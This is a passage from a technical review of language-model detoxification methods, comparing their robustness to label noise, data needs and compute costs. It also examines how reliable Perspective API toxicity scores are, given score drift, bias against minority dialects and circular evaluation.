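When 10% of the pairs had swapped labels, DPO kept only 57% of its benefit, and when 40% were swapped it kept none. If each swapped pair merely cancelled one correct pair, 10% of swaps would have left 80% of the benefit. With half of the pairs swapped, cancellation would have left toxicity unchanged, but the model became slightly more toxic than before training.

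Swapping a pair hardly affected ProFS because it only reverses the sign of the pair's difference, and the sums from which ProFS derives its directions don't depend on that sign. For example, if three pairs have the differences (3, 0), (2, 1) and (4, −1), swapping the second changes its difference to (−2, −1). The squares of the first coordinates still add up to 9 + 4 + 16 = 29, and the products of the two coordinates still add up to 0 + 2 − 4 = −2.

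A mean-difference vector lacks this protection. In the example, the average difference changes from (3, 0) to (1.67, −0.67). With many pairs, swapping a share $f$ of them multiplies the vector by $1-2f$ on average, so mislabeling 10% of the pairs shortens it by a fifth without changing its direction. A developer could compensate with a higher strength, but this would also amplify the noise. If half the pairs are mislabeled, the vector is zero on average, and a higher strength cannot restore the signal.

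Uppaal and colleagues report that DExperts' toxicity rose to 88% under label noise. They got this figure by swapping the expert and the anti-expert, which is equivalent to mislabelling every example, but they tested ProFS with only half the labels wrong. The 88% confirms that reversed steering makes a model toxic, but it doesn't measure how ordinary labelling mistakes affect DExperts.

Besides being swapped, a pair can also contain two harmless texts, so that the difference between them is all noise. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "toxic" texts in their data aren't entirely toxic. If a fifth of the pairs have no toxic text, the average signal is a fifth weaker, and ProFS can't recover the lost signal by ignoring signs. SRD produces such pairs whenever a model wrongly flags a harmless sentence and rewrites it.

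### SRD with more prompts

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the pairs that the 50-word lists collected from 3,000, 6,000 and 20,000 ToxiGen prompts. The table shows how many pairs three of the models collected:

| Model | 3,000 prompts | 6,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts | Pairs per prompt, smallest → largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,944 | 7,520 | 19,333 | 1.31 → 0.97 |
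| Llama-3-8B | 1,928 | 3,672 | 9,230 | 0.64 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,256 | 2,346 | 5,957 | 0.42 → 0.30 |

Llama-3.1-8B produced more than three times as many pairs as Qwen did from the same prompts. It may write more toxic text, check more often or raise more false alarms, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of the amount of useful data.

The number of pairs per prompt fell by 26 to 29% in all three models between the smallest and the largest run. The prompts in the largest run were evidently less provocative on average, since three different models are unlikely to show such similar drops for any other reason. Tests with 3,000 and 20,000 prompts therefore differ in the kind of text as well as the amount.

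Llama-3.2-3B's toxic ratio fell by 57% with pairs from 6,000 prompts and by 76% with pairs from 20,000. The untreated ratios differ (26.8% and 33.7%), so the two results came from different tests. The extra data may have caused the larger drop, but the larger training set may also have suited its test better.

As with list length, differences in learning rate make it unclear how much of the effect comes from the amount of data. Llama-3-8B's learning rate, for example, was three times as high with 6,000 prompts as with 3,000.

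Perplexity was about the same with 20,000 prompts as with 6,000, differing by less than 0.4 for every model. For the larger models, most of the increase over the untreated values had already occurred with 6,000 prompts.

The mean of the 50 highest toxicity scores among the rewrites rises with the amount of data, mostly because 50 rewrites are a smaller, more extreme share of a larger set. They are the worst 1.3% of 3,944 rewrites but only the worst 0.3% of 19,333. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean was 0.191 with 3,000 prompts, 0.229 with 6,000 and 0.280 with 20,000, and the other models show the same pattern.

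### Why fine-tuning can benefit from more data

More data can improve a steering vector only up to a limit, because even an accurate vector pushes every text in the same direction. Fine-tuning changes many more parameters and lets the model respond differently in different contexts, so it can benefit more from each new example.

The results on TET fit this explanation. Going from 32 to 1,024 examples cut the toxicity that remained after reinforcement learning by about half in Qwen-1.5B and Gemma, by 62% in DeepSeek-7B and by 20% in Qwen-7B. The same increase cut the toxicity that remained after LinEAS by 1% in Qwen-1.5B, 14% in Gemma, 22% in DeepSeek-7B and 10% in Qwen-7B. However, Rodríguez and colleagues chose the training settings for reinforcement learning separately for each dataset size, which may account for some of its larger gains.

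Rare kinds of abuse are another reason to collect more data. If a particular insult appears in one toxic comment in 1,000, a random sample of 650 toxic comments has only a 48% chance of containing it, while a collection of 160,000 should contain it about 160 times. An anti-expert trained on the small sample can learn the general tone of abuse, which is presumably why it does so well, but it can't learn an insult that isn't in the sample. Such gaps barely affect average scores on ordinary prompts.

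Fine-tuning also levels off eventually. DPO on GPT-2 Medium did no better with 1,000 pairs than with 500, and only about a point better with 2,000. In the earlier test by Lee and colleagues, DPO levelled off after about 6,000 pairs and cut toxicity by 54%, compared with 24% for the run with 2,000 pairs. DPO may therefore need several thousand pairs for its full effect on this model, though the two tests weren't identical and their untreated scores differ slightly.

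### Quality, variety and weighting

The choice of examples can matter more than their number. On ToxiGen prompts, SRD's pairs worked better than a larger set of pairs from ParaDetox, but SRD's pairs helped much less on ParaDetox prompts.

In the multilingual tests, more varied data helped DExperts but not Goodtriever. Each language got different comments instead of translations of the same ones, while the number of comments stayed the same.

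Translation quality seems to matter less than one might expect. Pozzobon and colleagues built stores for Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi with three translation models, and measured how closely each model's translations matched those of Google Translate. Better translation clearly went with lower toxicity only in Portuguese. In the other three languages, the model with middling translation quality gave the best results overall. A clumsy translation of an insult may still contain the words a toxic store needs.

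Careful selection can make a small dataset more effective. When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on polite rewrites in 2026, the toxicity probability was 0.18 when they kept the best of several versions of each text, compared with 0.26 when they used a single version. Producing and scoring the discarded versions takes extra work.

A large number of pairs can also hide a lot of repetition. SRD may rewrite one continuation several times, and the resulting pairs share much of their text. If pairs come in groups of $k$ and their noise has a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, $n$ pairs are worth about

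$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when a developer averages them. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, for instance, 6,000 pairs are worth 3,000. The formula concerns averages, so it applies to steering vectors more directly than to fine-tuning. But SRD's pairs probably overlap in a similar way, and a developer could check by training on only one pair per prompt.

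Weighting stored pairs by their closeness to the input makes a steering vector more relevant to that input but also noisier. CausalDetox's local vectors, which are weighted this way, did slightly better than its global vector with 256 pairs but worse with 64.

Unequal weights increase the noise further. For weights $w_i$ and equally noisy pairs, the average is as precise as an unweighted one over

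$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

pairs. If half of 100 pairs have a weight of 3 and the rest a weight of 1, the result is 200² / 500 = 80. The weighting pays off only if the favoured pairs are informative enough to make up for the 20 that it effectively throws away.

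## What the reduction costs

Developers do some of the work of detoxification once, before the model goes into use, by labeling data, building contrastive pairs and tuning. Extra models, searches and checks add computation for every token the model generates. A method that is easy to set up can therefore use the most resources in a busy service.

### Human labels and rewrites

Liu and colleagues built DExperts using 1.56 million comments from a public competition, so someone else had already paid for the labels. Labelling all the comments would cost roughly $139,000 if four annotators each spent ten seconds on every comment and earned $8 an hour (Liu and colleagues aimed to pay their own crowdworkers $7 to $9).

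Finding the 650 toxic comments that let DExperts match GeDi would cost much less, about $580 at the same assumed rates. Annotators would have to read about 6,500 comments to find them, because only about one in ten in this collection is toxic.

Rewriting a toxic sentence takes longer than labeling one. If writing and checking took three minutes per sentence at $8 an hour, 10,000 pairs like those in ParaDetox would cost $4,000. Developers can reuse the published ParaDetox pairs, so they would mainly pay for new pairs to cover a new language or a new kind of abuse.

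A classifier can replace the annotators. Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to label two small Goodtriever stores totalling 1.5 million tokens, or roughly 42,000 comments. Perspective's free tier accepts one request per second, according to Surana and colleagues, so labelling that many comments would take about 12 hours and cost nothing.

### Collecting pairs with SRD

SRD replaces the human work with computation. Zhang and colleagues measured how long the loop took to process 3,000 ToxiGen prompts on one A100 (a data-centre GPU) with vLLM, software that speeds up text generation. The last two columns are based on the assumption that these were the same runs as those with the 50-word list, for which the researchers give the number of pairs.

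| Model | Time for 3,000 prompts | Time per prompt | Pairs | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 hours | 3.6 s | 2,430 | 4.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 hours | 6.6 s | 1,256 | 15.8 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 hours | 7.8 s | 3,944 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.1 hours | 13.3 s | not given | not given |

Generating a pair took almost three times as long with Qwen2.5-7B as with the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B, because Qwen produced so few pairs. If each model kept the same speed, the full run of 20,000 prompts would take 20 hours on Llama-3.2-3B and 43 hours on Llama-3.1-8B.

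Zhang and colleagues list the time needed to build the data set as a limitation, but argue that with faster software it is no longer a primary bottleneck. That seems fair for a job that a developer runs once, but less convincing for a service that runs the loop on every request. They don't report how long the same models take without the loop, so we don't know how much time the checks and rewrites add. The reported times also leave out DPO training and, apparently, the 8,000 prompts used to build the list.

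### Tuning experts and steering vectors

DExperts needs two tuned models. Liu and colleagues give these times for one pass through the comments on a single Quadro 6000, an older GPU:

| Size of the experts | Non-toxic expert | Toxic anti-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 h 45 min | 18 min |
| Medium | 7 h 6 min | 47 min |
| Large | 14 h 35 min | 1 h 37 min |

The non-toxic expert accounts for about 90% of the tuning time, because its collection has nine times as many tokens as the anti-expert's. A developer could save time by tuning it on a smaller sample, since most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the anti-expert.

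A steering vector takes far less data, but choosing its strength requires examples too. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, used 128 pairs of examples to estimate each vector and another 200 examples to tune the settings, so 44% of the 456 examples went into tuning. They steered models towards toxicity and three other faults to produce training data for classifiers that detect these faults, but a developer steering away from toxicity has the same settings to tune.

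The toxicity data needed no new human labels because RealToxicityPrompts already comes with scores. The toxic examples came from the top 40% of the scale and the non-toxic ones from the bottom 40%.

The search for good settings also takes computation. For each combination of fault, steering method and model, Deshpande and colleagues tried ten strengths on 100 prompts, generating 1,000 responses of up to 256 tokens each for a single vector. Another language model then rated how well each response showed the fault. The search matters because only 41 of the 136 configurations they tested produced better training data than simply prompting the model to misbehave.

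To reduce the compute needed for the search, they propose a single target, the harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and diversity, each rescaled from 0 to 1. One very low score lowers a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. With scores of 1, 1 and 0.1, the average is 0.7 but the harmonic mean is 0.25, so a vector that makes the model repeat itself can't score well on steering success alone. For detoxification, the success score would measure low toxicity.

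### Extra time per output

Liu and colleagues timed continuations of up to 20 tokens from GPT-2 Large on the Quadro 6000. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Method | Seconds per continuation | Relative to untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large, or DAPT | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.248 | 2.6 |
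| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

DExperts reportedly needs two to three times as much computation as the base model, though this estimate is a little low for the large experts. Small experts offer the best trade-off because they reduced toxicity at least as well as large ones, although the text was less fluent. DAPT adds no computation at inference time because it changes the model's weights beforehand, as DPO and ProFS do.

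Two GPT-2 Small experts together have only a third as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, yet adding them doubled the generation time. A likely reason is that a model computes its layers one after another. GPT-2 Small has a third as many layers as GPT-2 Large, so running two of them increases the number of steps by two thirds. The rest of the slowdown may come from the overhead of running three models and combining their logits.

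The relative increase in computing time would be smaller with a much larger base model. If computing time were proportional to size, two experts with 1 billion parameters each would add about 3% to the computing time of a model with 70 billion.

Pozzobon and colleagues repeated the comparison on an A100, with large experts. GPT-2 Large took 0.0107 seconds per continuation, Goodtriever 0.0189 and DExperts 0.0334. Goodtriever adds 77% to the base model's time, and DExperts adds 212%. They count 774 million parameters for Goodtriever and three times as many for DExperts, but leave out Goodtriever's stores. The full stores have 51.1 million entries, each with a key of 1,280 numbers. At two bytes per number, the keys alone would fill about 131 gigabytes, though software can compress them. Stores of 1.5 million tokens, which lowered toxicity just as well, would need less than 4 gigabytes.

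Surana and colleagues found a much larger slowdown in their 2026 replication of DExperts. GPT-2 Small took 0.2 seconds per output on its own and 2.0 seconds with small experts. Three models of the same size should take roughly three times as long as one, so most of the tenfold increase probably comes from how they ran the models. They mention that loading all three strained the GPU's memory.

On ToxiGen prompts, the time rose to 3.2 seconds. The higher token limit is a simpler explanation for most of the increase than the "double penalty" Surana and colleagues describe, in which DExperts needs more computation on difficult prompts and still lets more toxicity through. They allowed 30 new tokens on ToxiGen instead of 20. That alone would raise the time from 2.0 seconds to 3.0, because DExperts does the same calculation for every token, whether or not the prompt is hateful.

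Basic activation steering adds very little computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at each of the 32 layers takes about 131,000 additions per token, less than 0.001% of the roughly 16 billion operations needed to generate the token. The actual delay depends on the software, and methods that also run a classifier or search for similar pairs require more computation.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

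Fine-tuning on SRD's pairs has a high one-time cost and no running cost, while DExperts is slower on every output. The break-even point is the number of outputs at which the total costs are equal:

$$N = \frac{F}{c}$$

$F$ is the one-time cost of fine-tuning and $c$ is the extra cost per output of the alternative.

No one has timed both methods on the same model, so an example for Llama-3.2-3B requires some assumptions:

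- DPO training takes a third as long as collecting the pairs.
- Llama-3.2-3B takes four times as long per token as GPT-2 Large, because it has about four times as many parameters.
- DExperts and Goodtriever slow it down by the same percentages as they slowed GPT-2 Large on the A100.
- The experts or stores already exist.

With 3,000 prompts, collecting takes 3 hours and training takes 1 hour, so $F$ is 14,400 seconds. For DExperts, $c$ is 4 × (0.0334 − 0.0107), or about 0.091 seconds per 20-token continuation. Dividing $F$ by $c$ gives about 159,000 continuations.

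| Prompts used for SRD | One-time cost | Break-even against DExperts | Break-even against Goodtriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4 hours | 159,000 continuations | 439,000 continuations |
| 20,000 | 26.7 hours | 1.06 million continuations | 2.9 million continuations |

These numbers are small. The standard test alone produces 250,000 continuations, 25 for each of 10,000 prompts. A service that writes a million 200-token replies a day generates the equivalent of 10 million such continuations, so even the larger SRD run would break even with DExperts in under three hours.

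If the developer also has to tune the experts, DExperts' total compute time includes that tuning. Liu and colleagues report that tuning large experts takes 16 hours, so the smaller SRD run could take less total compute time from the first output, although an A100 would shorten the tuning considerably.

The result is very different if people are paid to write the pairs. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the extra time for DExperts costs about 0.005 cents per continuation. The $4,000 estimated above for 10,000 human rewrites would cover that extra time for 79 million continuations, so the main saving from SRD is in wages.

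A developer who already runs the SRD loop on live traffic collects the pairs as a by-product, so tuning adds only the hour of training. If the loop takes 3.6 seconds per prompt and, as in the earlier invented example, uses 1.4 times as much computation as plain generation, the tuned model would save about 1 second per prompt and make up for the training time after roughly 3,500 prompts. Ordinary traffic would trigger fewer checks than ToxiGen does, so the saving per prompt would be smaller and more prompts would be needed.

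Break-even points also depend on how long the model stays in use. SRD's pairs come from the model being trained, so a developer who switches to a new model should collect them again. Goodtriever's stores also need rebuilding. DExperts can keep its experts if the new model has the same vocabulary. This gives it an advantage when models change often and traffic is light. The formula compares only costs, but the methods also differ in how much toxicity they remove.

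### Detoxification without a list or examples

Saglam and Kalogerias's TIDE (Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, takes this exchange of data for computation to its limit. It adjusts the embeddings of each prompt and learns nothing in advance.

TIDE can't calculate the best direction for the adjustment, because the toxicity classifier returns a score without showing how it arrived at it, so it tries random changes and measures what happens. If $X$ is the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity of the resulting continuation, the estimated direction is

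$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Each $U_i$ is a set of random numbers, $\mu$ is the size of the trial change, and $N$ is the number of trials, 8 or 16 in these experiments.

Suppose the embeddings were a single number and the continuation scored 0.80. With $\mu = 0.1$, a trial with $U = 1$ lowers the score to 0.70, and one with $U = -1$ raises it to 0.85. The two terms are −1 and −0.5, so their average, $g$, is −0.75. TIDE moves against $g$, so it increases the number.

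It then generates a new continuation and stops if the score is below 0.5. Otherwise it repeats the procedure, up to ten times. To keep the text sensible, every step has the same length and the embeddings can't turn too far from their original direction. The changes are so small that the nearest tokens are still those of the original prompt.

On the 1,199 difficult prompts, TIDE lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.639 to 0.003 and its EMT from 0.591 to 0.156, with three continuations at a temperature of 0.1. Perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53. RAD, at a setting with almost the same perplexity, had a toxicity probability of 0.120. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE has an advantage in this test, because it consults Perspective during its search and Perspective also scores the result. The 0.003 therefore mostly shows that the search nearly always reaches its own stopping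 point.

Each iteration requires $N+1$ continuations and as many toxicity scores. The third column multiplies this by the average number of iterations.

| Model | Average iterations | Continuations and scores per prompt | TIDE, mean time | TIDE, median time | RAD, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.15 | 54 | 8.99 s | 3.25 s | 1.00 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.63 | 15 | 2.93 s | 1.96 s | 1.16 s |
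| Gemma 2-2B | 2.40 | 22 | 4.54 s | 2.25 s | 1.17 s |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.17 | 29 | 4.42 s | 1.63 s | 0.61 s |

On Llama, TIDE took nine times as long as RAD, though Saglam and Kalogerias describe it as slightly slower. The GPU can generate the continuations of one iteration together, so 54 continuations take much less than 54 times as long as one. The medians are lower than the means because a few very toxic prompts need many iterations.

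At a temperature of 1, the score of a single continuation is too noisy to guide the search, so Saglam and Kalogerias averaged the scores of eight continuations for each trial. Each iteration then requires 72 continuations, and an average GPT-2 prompt requires about 160. With 25 continuations per prompt, the toxicity probability fell from 0.991 to zero, but perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98.

Some of this computation looks avoidable. In the published pseudocode, TIDE changes the embeddings before it first checks whether the score is below 0.5, so even a harmless prompt goes through one full iteration. On AttaQ, a milder set of prompts, only 10% led Llama to write anything toxic, yet TIDE averaged 1.14 iterations, or about 19 continuations. If TIDE checked the untreated continuation first, most prompts would not need the search.

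TIDE repeats its work for every prompt, so the time it takes per prompt doesn't fall with use. For Llama-3.1-8B, collecting SRD pairs from 3,000 prompts and training on them would take 8.7 hours under the assumption used above. If the hardware is comparable, TIDE would take as long to process about 3,500 difficult prompts. It is therefore better suited to someone with a few hundred prompts and no data than to a public chatbot.

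The number of scores TIDE needs can limit it more than the GPU does. At one Perspective request per second, 54 scores would take almost a minute per prompt, and Saglam and Kalogerias thank the Perspective team for raising their quota. After Perspective closes, TIDE will need another scorer, such as Detoxify, which a developer can run locally. TIDE requires no data from the person using it, but it depends on Perspective's judgements, and Perspective was trained on millions of comments that people had labelled.

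### Costs by method

The running costs below are relative to the untreated model, and the times come from different GPUs.

| Method | Data needed | One-time cost | Running cost | Who supplies the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | A word list | Compiling the list | Almost none | Whoever compiles the list |
| SRD loop | Prompts | Building the signal list | Checks and rewrites; total not measured | The model itself |
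| DPO on SRD pairs | Prompts | 3.0 hours per 3,000 prompts for a 3-billion-parameter model, plus training | None | The model itself |
| DPO on human pairs | Toxic sentences with polite rewrites | Writing and checking the rewrites, plus training | None | Crowdworkers |
| DExperts | Toxic and non-toxic comments | 3 to 16 hours of tuning for the full collection | 2.0 to 3.6 times the generation time | Human annotators |
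| Goodtriever | Toxic and non-toxic comments | Running the comments through the model once | 1.8 times the generation time, plus storage | Human annotators or a classifier |
| Activation steering | From 64 sentences to several hundred examples | Computing the vector and choosing its strength | Almost none for a fixed vector | Human annotators or a classifier |
| TIDE | None | Choosing settings on about 100 prompts | 15 to 54 continuations and scores per difficult prompt | The makers of the toxicity classifier |

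## How far the toxicity scores can be trusted

TIDE is an extreme case, but most results in this field depend on Perspective in some way, including the main tests of DExperts, Goodtriever and SRD. Several activation-steering experiments used other classifiers. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which use it to evaluate language models.

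Perspective's errors can change the ranking of methods because they don't affect all scores equally. They depend on the date of the test and on the wording and dialect of the text.

### Silent updates

GPT-2 Large has not changed since 2019, but its toxicity scores on the same 10,000 prompts fell between the 2021 DExperts results and the 2023 Goodtriever results. Its expected maximum toxicity (EMT) fell from 0.527 to 0.39, and its toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.25. The scores fell because Perspective, the tool that produces them, had changed; Jigsaw retrains it from time to time. A method with no effect, tested in 2023 and compared with the 2021 baseline, would have appeared to halve GPT-2's toxicity probability.

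The four researchers who built Goodtriever had already measured this drift in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023). When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 still did.

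Many of the changes in Perspective's scores were corrections. The fragment "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and one containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. Perspective had evidently become a better classifier, but its new scores were not comparable with the old ones.

Nor can a researcher correct old scores by multiplying them by a fixed factor. The rescored results that Pozzobon and colleagues published with Goodtriever show why:

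| Method | EMT, 2021 | EMT, 2023 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.39 | 26% |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.38 | 27% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.24 | 34% |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.27 | 37% |

DAPT reduces GPT-2's EMT by 19% with the 2021 scores and by 31% with the 2023 scores, although DAPT's texts were unchanged.

Scores can also drift quickly. UDDIA, another inference-time method, had an EMT of 0.332 when its developers published it and 0.236 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its output a few months later. They also rescored HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time, when it was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of its 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. One of OpenAI's models rose from 35th place to 23rd.

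Old prompt labels cause a subtler error. Researchers usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, using the labels from 2020. Nearly half of the prompts labeled toxic no longer count as toxic, and these tend to lead to milder continuations. A model therefore looks safer on toxic prompts than it would if researchers had rescored the prompts as well.

Perspective doesn't let users call an earlier version, so Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore every text in a comparison at the same time. They also advise publishing the models' outputs with the scores and the date of scoring, and treating results without published outputs as not safely comparable. By this standard, DetoxiGen's lead over the copied 2021 figures for DExperts is weak evidence that it reduces toxicity more. Comparisons within one set of experiments are much safer if the researchers scored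 everything at about the same time.

### Agreement with human judgement

To check Perspective's scores against human judgment, three of the researchers behind RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al.) rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs for toxicity. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the scores on the web documents, but only 0.65 on the GPT-2 outputs. The ratings and scores therefore share 69% of their variation on web text and 42% on GPT-2 outputs (the squares of the correlations).

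Perspective was trained on comments that people wrote on Wikipedia and news sites, so a language model's output differs from its training data. The standard test widens the difference by cutting every continuation off after 20 tokens. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that the cut can fall inside a word and leave "ass" at the end of a harmless sentence. They found that scores and human ratings tended to agree better on longer texts.

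According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. That is roughly 85 English words, so Perspective would not score the rest of a typical chatbot answer.

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind also studied how detoxification affects the agreement. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text after removing everything above a certain Perspective score. At test time, a separate classifier chose the least toxic of up to four outputs. With the strictest settings, toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic ones.

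People then rated 300 outputs for each setting, with at least three ratings per output. On average, human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did make the text less toxic. But among outputs that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap widened as detoxification got stronger. After strong detoxification, most of these high-scoring outputs were false positives. The raters also often disagreed with one another, with an agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

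Part of the explanation may be simple arithmetic. Gehman and colleagues treat a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic, whereas real text is mostly harmless. If a score $s$ is correct for such balanced data, and the true share of toxic texts is $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives the actual probability as

$$p = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

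A text that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic when half of all texts are toxic, a 27% chance when 4% are, and an 8% chance when 1% are. Detoxification lowers $\pi$, the proportion of texts that are toxic, so a larger share of the remaining high scores will be mistakes even if the classifier works as before. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that the scores are correct for model output.

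EMT and toxicity probability are especially vulnerable to these mistakes because both depend on the highest of 25 scores. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the classifier wrongly flags one output in 1,000. The model's toxicity probability would still be 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 0.025. In the Goodtriever comparison, DExperts scored 0.02 and Goodtriever 0.04. False positives could account for most of a difference that small.

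Perspective also often misses veiled hate, so a method can lower its scores by replacing open insults with polite contempt. This matters for SRD, whose prompts come from ToxiGen. Perspective flags a good deal of such text, but a low score for a rewrite is weak evidence that the prejudice has gone.

### Minorities and dialects

Some false positives are harmless sentences that mention gay people. Hartmann and colleagues report that in Jigsaw's own early tests, sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who tried to remove these remaining "toxic" outputs would mostly teach the model not to mention gay people.

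Dialect has a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in African American English and white-aligned English as prompts, and compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of 100 outputs per group:

| Model | Toxicity probability, African American English | Toxicity probability, white-aligned English | Human rating, African American English | Human rating, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
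| Standard | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictly filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The human ratings are averages over single outputs, so they are lower than the toxicity probabilities. The relevant comparison is the gap between the dialects, which is clear in Perspective's scores and absent from the human ratings. However, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, the human test could have missed a small difference.

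Detoxification can transfer this bias to the model. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied DAPT, PPLM and GeDi to GPT-2 Medium and measured how well the models still predicted harmless tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

Stronger steering widened the perplexity gap between African American English and white-aligned English. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English without steering, and nearly 400 times as high with strong GeDi steering. Xu and colleagues ran their main comparison at a strength of 0.3 because GeDi's usual value of 30 made perplexity almost infinite.

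They also had crowdworkers compare the methods' continuations of 100 tweets with those of plain GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but text quality fell more when the prompt was in African American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject, and GeDi continued one African American English prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the training labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments are also attacks on minorities, so the names of these groups become associated with toxicity. Xu and colleagues expect any method that learns from such labels to have the same fault. They used comments from the same Jigsaw collection as Goodtriever's stores, and DExperts also learned from Jigsaw comments, so both methods may well have this fault.

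A perplexity test may not reveal the problem. Suppose a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. The filtered model then gives each text at least $\epsilon$ times its old probability, and for a text of $n$ tokens the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) can rise by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

Welbl and colleagues show that a filter that threw away 99% of all texts about women would raise perplexity on a 100-token text about a woman by at most 4.7%. So although a large rise in perplexity for one group is evidence of bias, a small rise doesn't rule it out.

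SRD may avoid some of this. It uses no crowdworkers' labels, and if the toxic sentence and its rewrite both name the same group, DPO is unlikely to penalise the name. But the model that judges the sentences was trained on web text and human feedback, and may have picked up the same associations. Zhang and colleagues tested their tuned models on general knowledge, mathematics and hate detection, but those tests don't show whether SRD avoids the problem. Xu and colleagues' test would be easy to repeat on the tuned models, since it needs only harmless tweets in two dialects and the models' perplexities before and after training.

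### Methods that train on their own examiner

A method has an unfair advantage if its developers use Perspective to build it and then again to grade it. It can learn Perspective's mistakes along with its sound judgements, and the test will reward both. The methods differ a good deal in this respect:

| Method | Use of Perspective before grading |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary shifting and DAPT, 2020 test | Sorting the web documents used for training |
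| CMD | Deciding which parts of a text to rewrite |
| Goodtriever, automatic labels | Labelling the comments in both stores |
| TIDE | Scoring every trial continuation |
| DExperts and Goodtriever, human labels | None, but the labels come from Jigsaw's comments |
| SRD | None |

Zhang and colleagues say that DeStein also uses Perspective's scores to build its data. The same advantage may partly explain why Goodtriever had a lower EMT with Perspective labels than with human ones.

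Hartmann and colleagues include DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's scores. That appears to be a mistake, because Liu and colleagues trained it on the votes of human annotators. DExperts still has a weaker connection to Perspective, because Jigsaw collected those votes under much the same labelling scheme as Perspective's own training data. The two therefore probably miss some of the same toxic text.

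To reduce this circularity, Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier for the filter at test time, so that Perspective would not score text it had been used to select. They still filtered the training data with Perspective because it matched the test most closely. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that use Perspective to filter training data. If Perspective removes harmless text by or about a minority, the model never learns from that text, and a later test with Perspective won't detect the loss.

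### After 31 December 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. In February 2026, Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Perspective's closure ends the drift in its scores, but it also means nobody will be able to correct for past drift by scoring an old method and a new one together. To check SRD's results on ToxiGen, for example, a research group would have to generate the texts again and use another classifier, and a different result could come from either the new texts or the new classifier. Surana and colleagues stored all of Perspective's raw responses in their DExperts replication, so others can at least check their calculations.

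Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets between May and August 2026 and have published them. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts but has no separate entry for ToxiGen. Researchers can compare a new classifier's scores with Perspective's on the same texts, but the archive can't provide scores for text that models generate in future.

None of the replacements that Hartmann and colleagues consider satisfies them:

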